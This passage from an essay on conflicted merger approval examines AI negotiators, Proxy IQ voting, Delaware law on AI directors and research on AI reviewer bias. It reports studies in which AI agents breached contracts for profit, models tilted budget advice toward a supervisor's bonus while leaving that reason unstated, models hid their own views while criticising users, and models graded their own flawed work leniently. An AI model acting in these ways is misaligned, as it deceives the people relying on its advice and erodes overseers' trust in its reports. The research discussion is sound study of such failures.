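| Directors chosen by the minority | Directors need the controlling shareholder's support | Rewards elsewhere, passive voters | Several countries use it, but its effect on prices is unknown |
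| Advance court ruling | Hidden ties, uncertainty for companies | Weak bargaining, later rewards | Little record yet |
| Compulsory published report | Client can hide a refusal | Client chooses the expert | Premiums about 5% higher after a negative report |
| Minority vote | Committee gives way | Voters share its information | Large majorities for some badly flawed deals |
| Random assignment, central pay and re-checks | Client chooses and pays the ratifier | No true price to check against | Randomised experiment, but on pollution |

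The remedies work better together, because a veto is more useful to voters who have information from a source that the controlling shareholder and the board did not choose. At Southern Peru, a minority vote alone might not have stopped the deal, since shareholders would have read the same misleading proxy statement. An expert whom neither side had chosen or paid could have shown them how much more the company was giving up than it was receiving.

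The expert would also need instructions that required this comparison. Even a randomly assigned bank with no wish to please the client could drop the comparison, as Goldman did, if it could decide for itself what "fair" meant.

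## AI in negotiating and approving deals: present use and legal standing

The remedies described so far assume that people negotiate and approve deals. AI systems already do part of both jobs, though mostly for contracts much smaller than a merger. They also help large investors decide how to vote their shares. Delaware law allows AI a smaller role in board decisions.

### Letting an AI agent negotiate

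Companies first automated negotiations that were too small to be worth an employee's time. Since 2021, Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to bargain with some suppliers over discounts and payment terms, within limits that Walmart's staff set. Newer agents built on language models can discuss almost any term. A retailer can tolerate an agent's mistakes in a few of its thousands of supply contracts, but a company has less room for error in its own sale, which usually happens only once.

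Zhu and co-authors (2026) found that people bargaining with AI help preferred an adviser that left them in control, but did better when the AI negotiated for them. Their preference may still be reasonable, since a person who keeps control can stop a rare disaster that barely affects the average result. If people delegate to get better terms, they will see less of how the AI reached those terms and depend more on whoever checks the result.

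### Do AI agents write good contracts and keep them?

Most experiments on AI negotiation end when the two sides agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the agents kept their agreements. One agent played a customer with a budget and a minimum order, and the other played a catering supplier that had private information about its prices, spoilage and delivery losses. They negotiated a contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks of payments, production and chance events.

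When there was little uncertainty, the AI agents agreed on contracts that both sides could keep and that benefited both. They did much worse when there was more. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of AI models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. Unless the researchers told them to, the agents also seldom wrote clauses for what should happen if something went wrong.

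A simple rule of thumb did better than the AI agents in that setting. Rules of this kind start by demanding a large gain and lower the demand as the deadline approaches:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+(\eta_{\text{open}}-\eta_{\min})\left(1-(t/T)^{1/\beta}\right)$$

Here $\eta(t)$ is the gain demanded at time $t$, $T$ is the deadline, $\eta_{\min}$ is what the negotiator would get without a deal, and $\beta$ sets how early it lowers its demand. A negotiator that opens by demanding a gain of $100, and would get $20 without a deal, demands $60 at the halfway point if $\beta$ is 1 and $80 if $\beta$ is 0.5. It accepts the first offer that meets its current demand.

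The agents were worse at keeping contracts than at writing them. When the other side cooperated, the agents broke the agreement for extra profit in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling them not to break agreements, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but they earned significantly less.

These breach rates can determine whether such a contract is worth approving. Suppose a customer pays in advance, gains $40,000 if the supplier performs and loses $60,000 if it does not. The contract is worth signing only if the chance of a breach is below 40%. At 16% the customer gains $24,000 on average, and at 90% it loses $50,000. The wording is the same in both cases, so a ratifier who reads only the contract can't tell them apart. She also has to ask what would make the other side's agent perform. In ordinary business,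 one reason to perform is that the customer can sue, but the experiment's default conditions had no equivalent of a court.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software enforces the agreement. Two AI agents each had to cross a small board, using up one coloured chip per square. Each earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. On half the 80 boards, one agent could finish alone but the other needed its help.

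The stronger agent had little reason to give that help. If it finished alone in six moves, it scored 70 and its partner scored nothing. If it paid for one of its partner's squares, it scored 65 and its partner 75. Both would gain if the weaker agent then handed over 10 points, leaving the stronger agent with 75 and the weaker with 65, but the stronger agent had to pay first and trust its partner to repay it.

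Wyse and colleagues let the agents negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, a separate AI model turned the agreement into a structured record, both agents accepted it, and the program transferred the points automatically. In another, the agents' conversation served as the contract, and the model decided at each turn whether the contract covered a move. The researchers found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did.

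The tests used fairly small or old models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each model played only against a copy of itself. Current models may play better, but the stronger agent's difficulty came from the order of the payments, so a more capable agent would face it too. Automatic transfers are also easy when a program can track every chip, but it is harder for a program to check whether a company's managers ran the business properly between signing and closing.

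### From outside advice to Proxy IQ

On the approval side, lawyers use language models to search a target's contracts for troublesome clauses, and company staff use them to draft and summarise board papers. The clearest example of AI in approval itself is shareholder voting, where J.P. Morgan's asset manager has replaced outside advisers with its own AI system.

An investment manager that holds shares in thousands of companies has to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Most big managers hire proxy advisers, firms that research the proposals and recommend how to vote. According to Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen, in *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of this market by some estimates.

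Regulation helped create demand for proxy advice, much as *Van Gorkom* encouraged boards to buy fairness opinions. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traced this demand to a 1988 letter from the US Department of Labor, which treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of the manager's duty to the plan's members. Daly, a critic of proxy advisers, directs the SEC division that deals with investment managers. He said SEC letters, since withdrawn, had indicated that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to proxy advisers. Managers then began to outsource ordinary votes too, and may have seen the advice as legal protection.

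In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports from a company memo that a new AI platform, Proxy IQ, would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. In the memo, the company described itself as the first major investment firm to make this change. Wells Fargo also cut ties with ISS and moved to an internal platform that uses technology from Broadridge.

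J.P. Morgan made the change more gradually than the announcement suggests. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says that its staff stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations in the 2025 voting season. By 1 April 2026, the firm had also stopped using the advisers' research and data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires it to hand over the vote.

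### Who makes the final decision

People at J.P. Morgan remain responsible for the votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) assigns the votes to a proxy administrator, an employee who works with governance specialists and portfolio managers. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, though staff may depart from them. Staff judge mergers and contested board elections case by case, and may refer them to the portfolio managers and then to a committee of senior officers. Portfolio managers may disagree and vote their clients' shares differently, which happened on 2,198 proposals in 2025.

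Accounts of the AI system's role differ slightly. According to the stewardship report, it helps to assess filings, gather data and summarise research. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that it also gives portfolio managers recommendations. A recommendation would probably influence the managers more than data or a summary would, since they could accept it without reading anything else.

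The number of votes limits how much attention each can get. J.P. Morgan voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide in 2025 and had 31 governance specialists at the end of the year. That is about 3,250 proposals per specialist, or 13 every working day. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, and many proposals are routine. Still, on most proposals the final decision-maker must rely heavily on a fixed rule or someone else's summary. J.P. Morgan opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals that year, but that figure does not show whether it opposed the right ones.

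Proxy IQ's announced coverage also consists mainly of annual meetings, where shareholders elect directors and vote on executives' pay, but shareholders often vote on mergers at special meetings. Proxy IQ is therefore better evidence of how AI can support thousands of routine approvals than of how it would judge a company's price.

J.P. Morgan may have a conflict of interest when it votes on a merger, because the same group includes an investment bank. The guidelines give the example of a deal for which the bank provided the fairness opinion. J.P. Morgan may then exclude some staff, follow a fixed guideline or give the decision to an outside voting service. The asset manager can ask its committee to let it vote against such a deal itself. The guidelines offer no such exception for votes in favour, which makes sense because those would help the bank. So J.P. Morgan may still need an outside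 adviser for some of the votes where a fairness opinion matters most.

### One gatekeeper or another

J.P. Morgan argues for the change on the grounds that its votes should rest on its own research, not on the views of outside firms. Other investors also benefit if large managers stop making the same mistakes together. Suppose nine funds of equal size all follow an adviser who is wrong on 10% of proposals. All nine then vote the wrong way on those proposals. If each fund instead judged for itself and was wrong on 15% of proposals, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.6%. The benefit shrinks if the funds' AI systems tend to make the same errors.

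Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, argues that J.P. Morgan may be "quietly installing itself" as a new gatekeeper, controlling the voting machinery it used to criticise. He wants funds to let individual investors vote directly. The comparison with proxy advisers is only partly fair, because ISS sells advice to many investors and one recommendation can move a large part of the vote, whereas J.P. Morgan votes only for its own clients. But those clients have lost an outside opinion, and the company now doing the analysis belongs to a bank with an interest in pleasing its corporate clients.

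If the investors voted directly, studying a deal would not be worth their time, just as it was not for the shareholder who owned 500 shares. Many would ignore the ballot or ask their own AI systems how to vote.

Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, expect more investors to bring voting in-house but do not yet consider AI a substitute for human oversight. They think investors will still need a voting policy, controls and records of their reasons. Glass Lewis is adding AI to its own research but calls fully automated rivals unproven, though it has a commercial interest in criticizing them.

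The lawyers also advise companies to write their proxy statements with AI readers in mind, using consistent terms and explanations that are hard to misread. Clearer documents would help human shareholders too. But a company that knows which AI system will read its proxy statement could also test different wordings on that system and publish the one that gets the most favourable summary, which would be harder to do with human analysts.

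The SEC has not objected to the use of AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), SEC official Daly said in January that managers could use AI to help them decide how to vote, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. He did not announce a rule.

### The 2026 votes

Voting changed little in the first season after the announcement. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) counted 331 shareholder proposals on governance and sustainability at US companies, 34% fewer than a year earlier. Average support fell from 24.8% to 22.6% because a larger share of the proposals came from opponents of environmental and social policies, whose proposals almost always do badly. Support for the other proposals stayed at 28%. Cooley's *2026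 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) also found that voting mostly followed established patterns, and that results still differed sharply depending on ISS's recommendation.

These totals can't show whether Proxy IQ changed J.P. Morgan's votes. If J.P. Morgan held 3% of the shares in every company and switched from yes to no on one proposal in ten, average support would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. The link with ISS's recommendations doesn't prove that investors still follow ISS either, since investors may independently reach the same view from the same filings. A better test would compare J.P. Morgan's votes on similar proposals before and after the change, and check the cases where its staff overruled the system. Even that wouldn't show whether the new votes were better for its clients.

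### Why an AI system cannot join a committee

The law allows AI a larger role in shareholder votes than in board decisions. An investment firm can use software to help it decide how to vote its clients' shares. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporate law requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, and Section 141(c) requires board committees to consist of directors. An AI system therefore can't be a director or a voting member of a special committee, and it can't give the committee approval that the safe harbors in Section 144 require.

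A board could try to get around this by appointing two people who always vote as an AI system recommends. They would count as natural persons, but the committee would still have to act in good faith and without gross negligence to qualify for the safe harbor. A member who never considered refusing the system's advice would be open to the same criticism as the Trans Union directors, who approved a price without asking where it came from. A member who questioned the advice would be much safer, even if they usually followed it.

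Because directors must be human, there is also somebody to hold responsible. A shareholder can question a director under oath, sue her and, in serious cases, recover money from her. An AI system has no money or career to lose. In practice the difference is smaller, because charter waivers can shield directors from damages, as one did for Southern Peru's committee members.

### Relying on what an AI system produces

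Directors may still use AI systems as advisers. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

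Delaware's general definition of "person" includes companies and partnerships as well as individuals, so it covers an investment bank. It does not mention software. Whether directors are protected therefore probably depends on who presents the AI system's work to them:

| How the analysis reaches the board | Does section 141(e) protect reliance on it? |
|---|---|
| The finance chief presents a valuation made with AI | Probably |
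| A carefully chosen bank presents a valuation made with AI | Probably |
| A software company presents its system's valuation | Only if directors reasonably see the company as an expert in valuation |
| Directors put questions to an AI system themselves | Probably not |

These answers follow from the statute's wording, which a court could read differently. A director might argue, for instance, that an AI system's saved output is a company record, though that reading would let a company turn any unchecked answer into protected material by saving it.

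The wording sets conditions about expertise and careful selection for outsiders but not for officers. Oddly, directors may therefore get more protection when an employee pastes an AI system's valuation into a board paper than when a specialist software firm supplies it. The main limit is good faith. The court in *Van Gorkom* required "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors will find it harder to claim the protection if they approve a deal knowing that the finance chief can't explain why the system used a 9% discount rate.

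In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat directors' defense that they relied on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the advice, that they chose the expert carelessly, or that they missed an issue so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. All of these could apply to advice made with AI. A board that had tested a system on past deals and kept a record of its errors could show more care in choosing it than most boards can show in choosing a bank.

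Directors may lawfully consult an AI system directly. The special protection for reliance does not cover the system's advice, but the business judgment rule still protects directors who inform themselves properly. A director might reasonably use a system to find weak points in the bank's valuation and then ask the bankers about them. The bankers' answers would count as expert advice, and her questions would be evidence that she had not relied on it blindly.

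### Letting a firm be the board

Bainbridge and Henderson (2014), in *Boards-R-Us*, proposed dropping the requirement that directors be natural persons so that a company could hire a firm, which they called a "board service provider", to act as its board. Ordinary outside directors work part-time and separately, while a firm could employ specialists, spread its costs over many clients and pool the risk of being sued. Investors could also compare providers, because each firm's name would be attached to its results. Bainbridge and Henderson expected the change to make boards more accountable to markets and courts.

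Their proposal concerned firms of people, but it would also allow AI to do more of a board's work while somebody remained liable for it. A provider could use an AI system to review deals and pay damages if the reviews were poor. That liability would give the provider reason to test the system, buy insurance and decide which deals needed a person's attention. Making the AI system a director would create none of these incentives, because shareholders would have no one to collect from.

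A firm would have the usual weaknesses of anyone hired to approve deals. If the controlling shareholder chose it, it would want to be chosen again, like the small group of directors who sat on one bankrupt company's board after another. It might also want business from the buyer, as Barclays did at Del Monte. And if two or three providers served most large companies, a flaw in one provider's AI system could affect hundreds of boards at once. J.P. Morgan wanted to escape this kind of dependence when it dropped the proxy advisers.

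## Whether an AI reviewer would be independent

An AI reviewer has none of the usual financial reasons to approve a bad deal. It earns no contingent fee, gains nothing from a seat on the controlling shareholder's other boards, and loses nothing if eight months of talks end in a refusal. A language model can also read the merger agreement, the managers' forecasts and the bank's calculations in minutes, and reread them whenever someone changes a clause. By contrast, none of the Trans Union directors had read the merger agreement when Van Gorkom signed it.

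But a model can be lenient for reasons other than money. Researchers have begun to look for them, mostly in tasks much simpler than judging a merger, such as budget decisions, guessing games and marking other models' answers.

### Whom the model reports to

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model's place in a company changes its advice. It asked eight models from eight AI companies how much a fictional firm should spend on a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise the firm's operating income now but could reduce sales later. According to a memo, the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $9.84 million, so his bonus was safe. In the other half it was $9.77 million, and he would miss the bonus unless the firm saved $30,000.

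The researchers varied two sentences in the model's instructions. One said the model was accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm, and the other said it operated independently of the remaining two. The rest of the instructions told every model to be objective and to consider long-term value for shareholders, and did not list the bonus as a factor.

The experiment had 5,757 trials. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000 of the research money. The increase was 3.5 percentage points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor.

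Some of this may be sensible, since a company about to miss a target has a reason to save money whoever is asking. To account for this, So and Imas used the auditor's models as a baseline and attributed only the 3.8-point difference to the reporting line. They also included a placebo, a $75,000 equipment purchase. Accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over later years, so cancelling the purchase would not have helped the chief executive reach his target. The models' advice on the equipment did not detectably change when his bonus was at stake, which suggests that the models were not just becoming more cautious as the firm fell short.

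In a follow-up with four models, the researchers kept the chief executive as supervisor and changed who would receive the bonus. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus was his and 4.2 points when it was another executive's, and all four models cut more for his. In a third version, where nobody had a bonus and the firm was trying to meet its own earnings forecast, the extra cut was 13.6 points. So and Imas consider this version less comparable with the other two, but it suggests that the models may treat a supervisor's bonus as a company goal, though shareholders would be no better off if that were the reason for the cuts.

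Of the 320 research budgets that models proposed when the chief executive was about to miss his bonus, 30 were for $45,000, which saves exactly the missing $30,000, compared with none of the 320 proposed when his bonus was safe. In one trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that "the bonus should not be the primary driver", but its recommendation to the chief executive didn't mention the bonus and gave the lead chemist's departure as the reason to end the programme. So and Imas don't treat this as proof of concealment, since a short recommendation leaves out many things. A committee with a controlled mindset would produce similar documents.

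They also tried adding a sentence to the instructions. These are the results for four models:

| Instruction added | Extra cut when the bonus was at stake |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 points |
| Imagine that an outside auditor will review the advice | 11.1 points |
| Consider all stakeholders | 10.3 points |
| Identify any conflicts of interest first | 7.3 points |
| The bonus is a conflict and must not influence the advice | 1.9 points |

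Only the last of these had an effect clearly larger than chance, and it works only if whoever writes the instructions already knows about the conflict. Del Monte's directors could not have warned an AI reviewer about Barclays' dealings with KKR, because Barclays had hidden them.

The main result is less certain than its size suggests. The gap between the chief executive's models and the auditor's is only marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.065 on a one-sided test and 0.129 on a two-sided test. The evidence is somewhat stronger when So and Imas compare the chief executive's models with the board's and the auditor's together. Three of the eight models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) showed no positive effect. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot runs, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They also left out the strongest current models.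 But o4-mini favoured its supervisor by 8.6 points in the follow-up, so a model that shows no bias in one such test may still show it in another.

Human advisers seem to give way to the same pressure, as banks' unusually high discount rates in management buyouts suggest. So and Imas did not run their experiment on people, so nobody can say whether human advisers or AI models give way more. But a company can rerun a model with only the reporting line changed, which it can't do with a banker.

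### When the adviser's interest differs from the reader's

An AI reviewer's instructions may also give it an interest, for example if the buyer supplies the reviewer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the adviser sees a number and wants the reader's estimate to be somewhat too high. They collected 39,569 responses.

The models exaggerated by adding their own bias to the true number, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would typically write 0.62. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. On a scale where 1 means that the message reveals everything, the models scored about 0.82 at that bias, whereas the theory predicts at most 0.18. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts,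 though usually less than the models did.

This is encouraging, but vagueness gave the models no advantage in this experiment. The simulated reader had learned from many earlier messages how to correct for the exaggeration, and with such a reader, the theory's vague messages would have left the adviser worse off than plain ones. Some of the models could produce such vague messages. Once told how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct one in 84% to 99% of its messages. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser. A reader also can't correct for a bias she doesn't know about. Nobody had told Rural/Metro's directors that RBC was seeking business from the company's buyer.

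### Advice that leans toward the model's own view

Part of any decision to sell a company has no correct answer. InterOil's shareholders, for example, could reasonably have preferred either the safe price or the gamble on the gas field. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 220 questions with no correct answer, ranging from student debt to software design. Each model was first forced to pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user who leaned one way asked it for help thinking the question through.

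When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 in 1%. A model could also sound neutral and still favour one side. Muse Glimmer 30B stated no view of its own in its 282 policy replies, but took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions when forced to choose.

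In three of the models, the researchers could also read and alter the internal activity that showed whether the model agreed with the user. Pushing that activity the other way reversed the advice in two of the three, which is good evidence that the model's own pick helped cause the advice. All six models could still argue either side at nearly full strength when asked. A committee might therefore get a more balanced view by asking for separate cases for and against the deal than by asking what to do.

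Other AI models graded the replies, and the researchers used only one wording for each type of request, so the exact percentages may not apply in a boardroom. The questions were also more abstract than a vote on a $45 offer. Human directors also have opinions they seldom announce, but three directors are likely to have somewhat different leanings, whereas a popular model biased toward selling would push every board that consulted it toward a sale.

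### The company behind the model

The model's developer has its own interests, and it decides how to train the model and when to change it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this can make the developer a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has discretion that the other person can't properly check. Lange thinks developers undertake this when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for its users and invites them to rely on it over months, even if they disclaim it in the terms of service.

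A fiduciary's duty of loyalty is strict. A trustee breaks it by putting trust money into a business she profits from, even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under a conflict. According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it can't affect her judgment, and give up the activity if that fails too. The Delaware Supreme Court held RBC to a looser standard, under which the bank lost because it had knowingly misled the board.

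Lange argues that AI companies will find it harder than financial advisers to neutralise a conflict of interest. A client can examine an adviser's commission separately from her advice, but a developer that trains its model on how long people keep using it has built its commercial interest into the advice. Training on human ratings can also bias the advice, even without a commercial motive, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Managers who want a deal, and who decide whether to renew the software, might end up with a reviewer biased towards approving their deals.

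To protect users, Lange would separate the staff responsible for retaining customers from those who shape the model's behaviour, have outsiders review its training, and keep records of the reasons for each decision. He would also require notice before significant updates, which may be the most useful measure for deal review, since a committee that tested a model in March would learn little from the results if the developer changed the model in April.

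Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, says that AI assistants currently have no duty to disclose their conflicts of interest and argues that they should. He gives the example of a user who asks Grok about Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Tesla's special committee would face the same problem if it used Grok to assess a merger with SpaceX.

The main objection is that a company can't be loyal to two groups whose interests conflict. The developer's directors owe duties to its shareholders, who gain when customers stay longer and pay more. Lange attributes a similar objection to Khan and Pozen, who in 2019 criticised a broader proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across so many users, and worried that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange replies that a loyal company can still make a profit, as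 long as it doesn't sacrifice users' interests to do so. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices make money while owing their clients loyalty.

These replies are convincing when the conflict is incidental to the company's business, because complying with a legal duty is then just another expense. They are weaker when the company makes its money from the conflict, as with a companion app that earns more the longer its users stay. Deal review looks closer to the first case. A developer that charges a flat subscription loses little when a deal collapses, whereas the bank with a $43 million advisory fee loses nearly all of it. The more serious conflicts are likely to involve particular parties, for instance if the buyer is one of the developer's investors or largest customers. Banks often have such conflicts too, and boards at least know to ask about them.

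Lange's theory also fits deal review imperfectly, because he is mainly concerned with individuals who come to depend on an assistant over a long period. A special committee has its own lawyers and could require loyalty, disclosure and notice of updates in its contract with the developer. Since bankers' duties to their clients come mainly from contracts, a court might well treat an AI supplier the same way.

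### Models that favour their own work

If the same model negotiates a deal and reviews it, it is judging its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it, and all eight models did this to some extent. Because the models ranked the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the gap. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller.

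Even with strict criteria, an AI reviewer can be too lenient on its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used pass-or-fail requirements that a program could check. In the coding test, GPT-5 judged 97% of the requirements correctly, more than any other model. Yet it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. This need not be favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code will probably misunderstand it again while checking. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

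Using a sister model as the reviewer is not a full solution either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older model families and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges still supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers allowed for how predictable the text was to the judge. The order of the answers was a larger problem, unrelated to family. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of comparisons. A committee that used such a model to compare two bids could get a different winner by changing which bid came first.

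Human advisers who helped build a deal have a similar bias, and a board can respond by hiring a second firm. The equivalent for AI is a reviewer from a different developer, which should reduce favouritism but may still make the same mistakes.

### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose a negotiating agent and a reviewer each wrongly accept 10% of bad deals. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same bad deal only 1% of the time. If one tends to go wrong where the other does, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

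$$P(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of bad deals that each accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. With both shares at 10%, the first term is 1% and the product of the square roots is 9%. At a correlation of 0.5, we add half of that 9% to the 1%, so both accept 5.5% of bad deals.

| Correlation | Bad deals both accept, out of 1,000 | Negotiator's mistakes the reviewer catches |
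|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.68 | 71 | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The last column matters most to the principal. The negotiator has mistakenly accepted 100 of the 1,000 bad deals, and the reviewer's job is to stop them. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer stops 45 and lets 55 through, even though it rejects nine out of ten bad deals when tested alone.

The two correlations in the table that aren't round numbers come from experiments. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model answering forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A committee that ran its AI reviewer ten times and got ten approvals would learn little more than it had from the first.

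Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and found lower correlations. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. By one internal measure, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% and 8.9%, and by another measure that share was slightly higher for different families. The formula helps to explain this. If both error rates are 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 7% reduces them to 2.8%. A committee may therefore do better to choose the most accurate reviewer than to choose one from a different model family.

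Unfortunately, more accurate AI models tend to be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated, even when different companies built them with different designs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Tests on law and estimation, which are closer to the work of reviewing a deal, point the same way. On questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, which have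 something in common with valuations. Different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, with no clear difference between models of the same family and others. (That figure describes how far off the estimates were, so it can't go straight into the formula, which is for yes-or-no mistakes.)

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. An examiner gives both models a statement and its opposite, for example that a supplier may end a contract early without paying, and that it may not. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted, depending on the test. It can't reveal an error when both models accept the false statement and reject its opposite,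 as would be expected if both had misread the clause.

Ordinary groups of people seem to make more varied mistakes than groups of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes on similar questions. This comparison favors people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human readers as the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

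Special committees differ from ordinary groups of people, though. The members of Southern Peru's committee all relied on the same Goldman presentations, so their mistakes were far from independent. Nobody has measured the correlation between a committee's errors and those of the bank that advises it, so a pair of AI models with a correlation of 0.5 may be no worse. Pairing a person with a model might do better than either arrangement if the two make different mistakes, but Kohli treats the value of such mixed panels as an open question.

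## Neutral AI go-betweens and terms a machine can check

Software can help with a deal without judging whether the whole deal is fair. An AI go-between can talk privately to both sides after they sign and suggest terms that both might prefer. A program can check a contract for contradictions or stop an AI agent from breaking it.

### Improving a deal after signing

Negotiators often miss changes that would help both sides, because each side hides what it wants. Suppose a café chain agrees to buy coffee machines for $100,000, with delivery in 60 days and payment 60 days later. The chain has not mentioned that it is opening new cafés next month. Delivery in 30 days would be worth $5,000 to it and cost the supplier $1,000. The supplier has not mentioned that it is short of cash. Payment on delivery would be worth $3,000 to it and cost the chain $500. Making both changes would leave the chain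 $4,500 better off and the supplier $2,000 better off.

In 1985 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a way to find such changes, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The parties first sign a deal. A neutral third party then hears each side in private and proposes a new deal, which replaces the signed one only if both accept it. Raiffa (2003), in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, drafted a letter in which such a third party promises confidentiality and asks for "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth". The parties need not reveal the worst terms they would have accepted, because the signed deal is now the minimum for both.

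Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain why people might share more information after signing. While the price is open, the supplier could use the chain's deadline to demand up to $5,000 more. Once they have signed, the supplier can't raise the price without the chain's consent, so the chain risks little by admitting it is in a hurry. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020) in which suppliers knew where a buyer most wanted a project built. When that site was also the cheapest for the suppliers, naming it before the auction could push the price down. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended the site, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards.

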